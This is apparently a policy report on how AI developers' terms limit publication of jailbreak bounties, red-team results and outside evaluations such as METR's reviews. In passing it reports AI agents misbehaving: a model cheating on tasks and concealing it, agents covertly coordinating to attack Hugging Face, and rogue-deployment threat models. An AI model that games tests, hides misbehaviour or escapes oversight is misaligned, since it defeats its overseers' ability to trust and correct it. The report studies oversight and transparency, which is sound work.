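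The same policies allow "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking". That sentence comes in a passage about using OpenAI's models to train rival ones and applies within the limits set there, so it probably doesn't override the ban on circumvention. Researchers can probably measure how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful questions, but probably can't search for a prompt that stops it refusing, although many useful studies do both.

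OpenAI's researcher programme is hard to reconcile with these bans. The topics OpenAI wants to fund include approaches to red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the behaviour of models under adversarial inputs. Arguably, OpenAI has solicited any safety test it has agreed to subsidise, but participants must still follow the usage policies, and the programme offers no exemption in advance.

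A researcher who wants to be certain that they may attack a model can ask OpenAI for permission. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. These exceptions may require written terms and apply only under the conditions OpenAI approved. The researcher has to negotiate the permission with OpenAI, which can ask for control over publication in return. The public bug bounty is not an alternative for jailbreaks, because OpenAI (2026) excludes them and sends them to private campaigns, which have their own confidentiality rules.

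### Early access without a publication clause

OpenAI's standard *Service terms* (2026) cover alpha, preview, early access and beta features in a section called "Beta Services". The company offers these features as they are and disclaims all warranties. The section contains no duty of confidentiality and no limit on publishing test results.

OpenAI has used the beta category for unreleased models. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini, under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024). Those terms limit use to safety research and forbid participants from sharing their access, training models on the outputs or trying to extract OpenAI's technology. OpenAI may read prompts and outputs to enforce the terms. Participants don't have to give OpenAI any feedback, and the terms have no clause on review, approval or publication.

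Participants may not have been free to publish a jailbreak immediately. The early access terms applied in addition to the *Business Terms*, whose confidentiality clause covers anything the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. That might well include a weakness in a model that nobody else can use. However, the same terms made the researcher the owner of the outputs. OpenAI may also have set further conditions for successful applicants. On the published wording, though, these researchers had a better claim to publish than a contracted tester of a similar model.

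### Government testing

Government institutes have bargaining power that an academic lacks, but much less of their paperwork is public. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST announced that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

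The announcement doesn't mention publication, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 40 evaluations led to a public report or whether a developer may review or block one. NIST lists its purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and helping the government understand what AI can do and how countries compare, but doesn't list informing the public. The agency's earlier memoranda provided for sharing results confidentially, so publication is probably the exception. The ARIA agreement has freer terms, but it covers tests that are much less dangerous.

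The clearest public evidence on UK AISI's terms comes from developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute. For Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI tested one pre-release version for hacking ability and an unreleased version for signs of misalignment, with full access to the chain of thought. Anthropic's answer implies that UK AISI could publish its findings after company review and possible redaction. OpenAI lists UK AISI both among testers that have published their own work and among those that sometimes prefer to keep their full findings internal. Together, these answers suggest that UK AISI has a right to publish, subject to review, and chooses when to use it, though the agreements themselves could be more complicated.

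A government tester might have good reasons not to publish. If part of a test is classified, its staff can't publish that part even if the developer agrees. A detailed report on how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Deep access also makes publishing harder. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its internal policy on biological content and the chains of thought of its monitoring models. A full account of how UK AISI beat those defences would also describe how they work.

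Institutes may also hold back because they depend on developers' cooperation. An institute that embarrasses a developer risks getting the next model later or with less information, so it may restrain itself without anyone asking it to. No public evidence shows this happening at CAISI or UK AISI, but outsiders could not distinguish it from the preference for privacy that OpenAI describes, and that description is OpenAI's own. The dispute over Project Glasswing showed how hard it can be to establish which side wanted a confidentiality term.

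The public can also learn about a government institute's findings from the developer rather than from a government report, in which case the developer decides how much to reveal. OpenAI, for example, published an account of the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. Institutes sometimes publish results without naming the developer, so readers can't tell whose model an attack worked on.

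### Does deeper access mean fewer rights?

OpenAI's publication terms mostly depend on whether the model has been released. A customer who tests a public model needs no approval to publish. A contracted tester who works on a model before release needs written approval to publish, and Transluce's staff may not publish any results related to internal-only models.

The pattern is much weaker across companies. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind reported giving testers shallower access than OpenAI did, but also less say over publication. Google DeepMind's testers got a model with the safety filters turned off, while OpenAI's most favoured testers got a helpful-only model or its equivalent. Some paid bounties also don't fit the pattern, because they require total secrecy about findings on a model that anyone can use.

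Some outsiders have also seen confidential material and kept a good deal of freedom to publish. Anthropic gave METR non-public information for a review of its February 2026 risk report, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's pilot on usage data is better documented. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that Anthropic found inconvenient.

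The terms were unusually narrow, but Anthropic had already filtered what the researchers saw. They never had the conversations. Anthropic used its own tool to sort them into categories, and its staff checked every category before handing over the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the share the company redacted or removed.

| Research group | Share of categories redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
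|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic also dropped all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading categories. The Oxford percentages exclude that question. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share first write-ups. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its tool's methods.

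These numbers are small, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. The company also released the same data to the public, so other people can check the groups' conclusions against it. For research on how people use AI at work, or how they feel about it, this arrangement leaves the groups nearly independent.

This arrangement would be less useful to someone studying attacks. Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse, including requests for help with prohibited activities, but redacted descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The second ground for review, information that could help people break the usage policies, would also cover almost any working jailbreak. A researcher could have used this data to show what people tried to do with Claude, but would have struggled to show which methods worked.

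## Why do most paid jailbreak findings stay confidential?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. Researchers usually have to join a private programme to be paid for one, and OpenAI's private programme requires a non-disclosure agreement. As a result, researchers who are paid for a jailbreak often can't publish it.

These programmes are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic started an invitation-only programme that month and said it planned to open it more broadly later.

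### How an invitation-only bounty works

OpenAI's biology bounties are the best-documented example. The company ran them for ChatGPT agent from July 2025, GPT-5 from September 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. It then turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026).

To join OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to apply with their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI wanted people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and it also invited testers it already trusted. Everyone it accepted had to sign the non-disclosure agreement.

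Participants then try to make the model answer a fixed set of forbidden questions. To win the top prize, a single prompt must get all of them answered in a chat with no earlier messages. From the GPT-5 round on, the prompt also had to work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without setting off OpenAI's automated checks. In 2025, OpenAI also offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. It can also pay smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

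| Start of round | System under attack | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype filter | 10 | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an unreleased filter | Not announced | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
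| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 |

The fixed list of questions gives "universal" a definite meaning and lets the company judge every submission by the same standard. But it doesn't make the rounds comparable, because OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five in April 2026 and outsiders can't tell whether the five were harder. Even a published count of winners would be hard to interpret without some description of the questions.

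### What OpenAI's participants agree to keep secret

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) states the terms for ChatGPT agent: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5 and again in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). For the ongoing programme, it has said only that participants will sign an agreement.

Each of the four nouns keeps something different confidential. The prompts are the attacks, and the completions are the model's answers. "Findings" would include a success rate, or even the fact that an attack worked. "Communications" would include OpenAI's replies, so a participant couldn't reveal that OpenAI had rejected a submission as not universal, or had accepted it but not fixed the flaw. The sentence also covers failures, so a biologist who spent a hundred hours on GPT-5 without finding a jailbreak couldn't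 report that, although it would make OpenAI look good.

OpenAI's announcements don't include the agreement. They don't make clear whether the secrecy ends when OpenAI fixes the flaw or retires the model, or whether it covers a method the participant knew before joining. They also don't mention a way to request permission to publish, though OpenAI's pre-deployment testers have a procedure for that.

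The secrecy is odd because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack them. A researcher with an ordinary account could have found the same jailbreak and published it, at the risk of losing the account. Bounty participants got permission to attack, the list of questions and a chance at the prize, and in return they gave up the right to publish. For the first three rounds, OpenAI reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so someone who found another a day later might have received little or nothing and would still have had to keep it confidential.

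In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the prize without saying whether anyone had won it. The company may have wanted people to try harder because nobody had won, or someone may have won and OpenAI thought the result was worth more. Its announcement did not say how many participants, hours, submissions or partial awards there had been in any earlier round. OpenAI also said it would tell its researchers about future changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which model the programme covers now.

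The Future of Life Institute lists the biology bounty among the evaluations in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5. But the bounty tested the model after release, so a report published at launch could describe the plan and hardly the outcome. Readers can't tell from that report whether any of the skilled people OpenAI invited broke the safeguards, so they can't use the bounty to judge how good the safeguards are.

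### What the public bounties pay for

OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers jailbreaks only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. Many jailbreaks would fail the second condition because a developer often can't fix them with a single patch, the way it would fix a software bug. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. The public programme does accept one kind of model output, which is text that reveals OpenAI's proprietary information about the model's reasoning.

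Ordinary security flaws can earn far more than jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI made exceptional critical findings eligible for $172,000, more than three times the prize for a universal biology jailbreak. The two are hard to compare, though, because a critical security flaw might expose every customer's data.

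Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic asks people to report safety problems by email instead. The publication terms for flaws in scope are fairly generous. Anthropic supports the researcher's right to disclose publicly and asks only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and never to stop researchers from telling other companies about similar flaws in their products.

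The researcher may not reveal even that a flaw exists before getting written confirmation from Anthropic, and the rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Read literally, the rules let Anthropic delay disclosure indefinitely, although the company describes the requirement as a matter of coordination.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has similar terms and also excludes adversarial testing of models. Neither document therefore clearly gives a jailbreak researcher the right to publish or safe harbour protection, which covers research done in accordance with the policy. But neither clearly requires someone who emails a jailbreak to keep it confidential.

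The email route also offers no reward and no clear promise of an answer. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a researcher had complained that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company wasn't replying. In July, the researcher and collaborators from SEI CERT, a security research group, had described several ways around the safeguards. This is only one side's account, but the public rules gave no timeframe for a reply.

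In summer 2026, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help out of Claude Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The announcement mentions no prize or publication terms.

### What Anthropic reported from its private bounty

Anthropic has published much more about its first round than OpenAI has about any of its biology bounties. That round tested a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content.

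Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a filter and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. They could use any technique they liked, but none of them found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Because the paper gives the effort as well as the outcome, readers can see that the filter survived a serious attack.

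But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so it might not have been practical for a real product. Anthropic then built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of harmless requests refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

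In the private bounty, 183 people attacked the version of the filter that needed more compute to run, and the machine-written prompts were tested on the version that needed less. Anthropic is open about the difference between the two versions, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that 183 people had failed to break the one that needed less compute.

The announcement also omits some details of the private round. It gives no figure for partial success, so a reader can't tell whether the best attempt unlocked two questions or nine. That difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether its defence is nearly broken. The announcement includes thanks to Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the British government's institute for attacking other prototypes, but not their results.

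Later rounds are harder to follow. The May 2025 bounty lasted only a few days, and Anthropic then moved its participants to a new private programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums. Those jailbreaks are already public, so little about them is left to keep confidential, except perhaps that they work.

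### What a public contest added

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the filtered model online for a week and let anyone attack it. The contest had eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added a $10,000 prize for the first person to get through all eight and a $20,000 prize for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The filter held for five days. In the last two days, four participants (one of them a team of two) got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one. It named all four and paid them a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

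| | Private bounty | Public contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Got detailed answers to every question | Not reported | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are too small to conclude that the public crowd succeeded where the invited experts had failed. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the contest's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. The private result would therefore be unsurprising even if both systems were equally strong.

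Two conditions also made the contest easier than real misuse would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have updated the filter as it noticed attacks.

The contest report is still the better record because it lets readers disagree with Anthropic. Someone who cares whether dangerous answers got out can count four successes instead of one. Anthropic explained that the borderline jailbreak required supplying parts of the answer and making considerable changes for some questions, and readers can decide how much that matters. A participant in OpenAI's bounty couldn't publicly dispute a similar judgement.

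Anthropic even reported mistakes in its grading. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and rerunning an improved version would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. The 339 participants are also the 339 people who passed the first question, so the total seems to leave out anyone who tried it and failed.

The contest was less clear about what participants could publish on their own. Anthropic asked them to follow its disclosure policy, but the version it issued four days after the contest closed doesn't cover adversarial testing of models. If the earlier version didn't cover it either, participants had no rule for publishing a successful attack.

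### Is the subject too dangerous for publication?

Secrecy is most justified in biology bounties, where the questions are chosen because good answers to them would be dangerous. A published answer stays dangerous even after the developer fixes the jailbreak, so there is good reason to keep the completions secret permanently. The questions may need to stay secret too, since a list of what experts most want blocked could guide an attacker. The jailbreak prompt is at least as sensitive while it still works.

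Anthropic has built this reasoning into a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. On the last measure, a method that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The four scores together set a minimum rating, which Anthropic can raise but not lower.

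This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also means that a researcher can make a jailbreak's official rating worse by publishing it. The zero is justified only if nobody else finds the method, and the developer can't be sure of that.

In the same post, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible public disclosure of software flaws does more good than harm because it helps defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks of closed models, because only the developer can repair the model, whereas thousands of organisations can protect themselves when a flaw in widely used software becomes public. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, and customers may be relying on the safeguard, but customers need to know only that the weakness exists, not which prompt exploits it.

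These reasons don't apply to totals. The number of participants, the hours they spent, how many fully or partly succeeded, and how long a fix took would reveal no biological information. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies may cite "infohazards", or information that is dangerous to spread, to limit transparency. A developer worried that a high success count would attract attackers could publish it after the fix, although whether such delays make users safer is a separate question. Anthropic's contest is the best evidence against the general objection to publishing, because it involved questions about chemical weapons and the company still published its counts and the broad types of technique that worked.

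Outside testers have published comparable information about biology. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that an early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the separate biology filters were switched off. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. After the report, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The public can read about the flaw, the fix and the dates without learning anything that would help someone evade screening.

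This was a pre-release test, however, and its outcome was fairly favorable to OpenAI, because the versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests all along and the company had responded quickly to the weakness. The case shows that the time taken to fix a biology-related weakness can be published, but OpenAI might not have agreed to the same openness about a universal jailbreak of a product already in use.

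Counts can also come from independent groups that collect jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that when one such group, 0DIN, tried previously known jailbreaks on three Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These figures suggest that Anthropic's safeguards improved a lot but still failed against some known jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. Readers also have to trust 0DIN's judgement of what counts as working, as they do a developer's.

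The public can check little when neither side of a dispute publishes data, as with Fable 5. In June 2026, one researcher claimed to have broken the model. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right without a shared set of questions.

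A few weeks later Anthropic did publish a figure. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak behind US export controls "in over 99% of cases". By then the government was involved, and Anthropic had a strong reason to show that the fix worked. OpenAI could give the same kind of figure for any jailbreak its biology bounty has paid for, without publishing any of the prompt.

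## What has developer review changed in published reports?

Unlike bounty participants, some contracted testers can say what a developer kept out of the public record. METR adds notes to its reports explaining what the developer was entitled to remove and, often, what it did remove. The removals METR disclosed in 2025 were small, but in November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

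METR mainly studies whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own, such as automating AI research or acting against their developer. Its reports are therefore indirect evidence of how developers review attack results. They still show how developers use their rights over a text, and OpenAI's approval clause covers every kind of finding.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

METR's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, went through OpenAI's review first. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in an online comment:

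- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist is probably the most important of the three. METR uses it to ask a developer about things outsiders can't test, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide relevant information. METR's conclusions depend partly on the answers, and without the exact wording, readers can't tell how carefully the developer hedged. The missing context about the interim report might have shown what OpenAI knew six days before it released the model.

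Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. METR published a review of these experiments in October 2025. OpenAI had asked for one material edit, the removal of a reference to differences between its published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR removed the reference and told readers that it had.

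The edit was small, but it concerned METR's main remaining complaint. METR had compared OpenAI's draft with the paper while discussing its request for clear criteria for "High" capability, one of the danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. That request was the only urgent recommendation that METR judged OpenAI had only partially addressed. METR was still able to write that OpenAI had not published clear criteria and had mentioned internal thresholds without sharing them. But readers cannot see what OpenAI changed between the draft and the paper, so only people who saw the draft can judge whether the change was trivial.

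METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on 14 November and published the report on 19 November, so approval took at most five days. METR listed no specific cuts this time. It published summaries of OpenAI's answers to the checklist but warned that it had not independently verified them.

One of those summaries says only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions." METR was estimating how capable OpenAI's models might become by April 2026, and it assumed that OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally for 60 days before the release. OpenAI then gave METR information that let it settle this point more confidently, and METR wrote that its cautious upper limit was justified. Readers can't check whether the confidential information supports that limit.

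### The right to block and its use

METR wrote in a footnote to its Codex-Max report that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. But the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR said it changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and made no other change that it considered problematic.

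Because the understanding between METR and OpenAI was informal, OpenAI could have relied on the contract instead if METR had concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. METR made this point itself and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also defended the arrangement, arguing that developers can share technical details more freely if they can check that a report doesn't leak them.

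OpenAI's lawyers and communications team both had to approve the Codex-Max report. Checking for trade secrets is an obvious job for lawyers. The communications team's role is harder to reconcile with a review limited to confidentiality, because such a team normally looks after a company's public image, though it may only have been coordinating the announcement.

The same terms applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the report includes much that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR therefore didn't consider any of its figures robust. It also wrote that the model had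 concealed misbehaviour, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had reported to it.

So OpenAI did not use its approval right to remove everything unfavourable. METR went on to argue that the misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably catch worse. The argument is reasonable, and METR gives no sign that OpenAI asked for it, but a sceptical reader may discount it because OpenAI could have blocked it. An approval right can therefore hurt the developer too, by making even honest praise look less credible.

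### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

With Anthropic, METR has more often reviewed the company's own safety reports. The first was a 2025 report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the comments had to cover four points:

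1. the general nature and extent of the redactions
2. whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
3. whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
4. whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic had marked each one in the text. The company gave two reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both and thought the balance reasonable.

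METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR wanted the public version to summarise it. Anthropic added a note saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. The figures stayed secret, and METR agreed that they should.

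METR's questions also changed Anthropic's report. Anthropic had first answered that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its visible reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, and some of the published ones were new. From the final counts alone, readers would underestimate how much the two sides had disagreed, but METR gives both sets of numbers.

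Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It had planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but by the time of writing it had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Confidentiality terms also affect what testers can learn from each other. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4, and METR talked to Apollo about what it had observed only after receiving permission. Without such permission, two testers who found the same flaw in an unreleased model might never learn that the other had found it too.

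METR reviewed the February and March 2026 versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). In May it did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended that readers use the original review (METR, 2026). Publishing both versions lets readers follow how a developer's argument changed under criticism, while the edit OpenAI requested to the gpt-oss review had the opposite effect.

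However, reviewers do not always publish a judgement of redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions from Anthropic to comment on and did not assess whether the company was right to withhold evidence.

### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

In May 2026 METR published a report that covered four developers at once and gave them no right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. The process had five steps:

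1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have them redacted or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

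METR therefore needed the companies' approval to publish their confidential facts, but only had to give them notice of the report itself. A company could object to a conclusion that METR could support with public or approved facts, but could not stop its publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

Each company could also leave the exercise for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until the company had approved the release of some non-public information. A company would have had the most bargaining power just after reading its private report, when it knew what METR thought and could still withdraw silently. The four named companies stayed. There is no evidence that a fifth took part and left, but METR had agreed to keep any such exit secret.

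METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies was one reason it offered the silent exit and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

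Any careful author would leave out a weak claim on a side issue, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and the report mentions only the unflattering kind. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because customers and regulators would like to know which company monitors its agents best, and METR was unusually well placed to tell them.

METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had redacted no further information that was important to its conclusions. It also explained that the companies had removed interesting supporting details and that it mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant. Readers can therefore learn from the statement whether METR thought the removals mattered, but not how many there were.

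### What developers removed in late 2026

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators publish the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

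The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of the name one agent chose for itself. Readers still learned how many agents took part and what they did, but they have to trust the investigators' paraphrases for some of the agents' reasons.

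Wijk and colleagues also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In 2025, METR had said that OpenAI's reviews led to no changes in tone. The new edits may have been improvements, and the investigators stood by their substantive claims. But they also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

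The investigators also benefited from showing OpenAI their findings early. They had planned to spend two days at the company. In their first two reports, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data and whether it was complete. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts. They spent six days there in total and believed that the additional data greatly strengthened the report. Publishing after two days without consulting OpenAI would have given them more control over the text but left them with weaker evidence.

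METR is also due to report on an inquiry, announced in September 2026, into incidents involving Anthropic's agents. On 5 December, METR's front page featured the Hugging Face investigation but no report on the Claude incidents. A front page isn't a complete list of publications, and a few months is not long for such work, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic has blocked anything.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

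Two reviews were published within about two weeks of each other, one under the older terms and one under the newer terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after the company's feedback and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions.

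The second was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

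Anthropic removed nothing when it held a veto and a great deal under the newer arrangement. The difference in access probably explains this. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the second study, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on training compute, staffing and internal use of AI. This gave them far more confidential material to draw on. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has interfered, because it also depends on how much confidential material the testers saw.

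Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is commercial, but for a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, it is also about safety. Outsiders can't separate the two motives because the same redaction serves both. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

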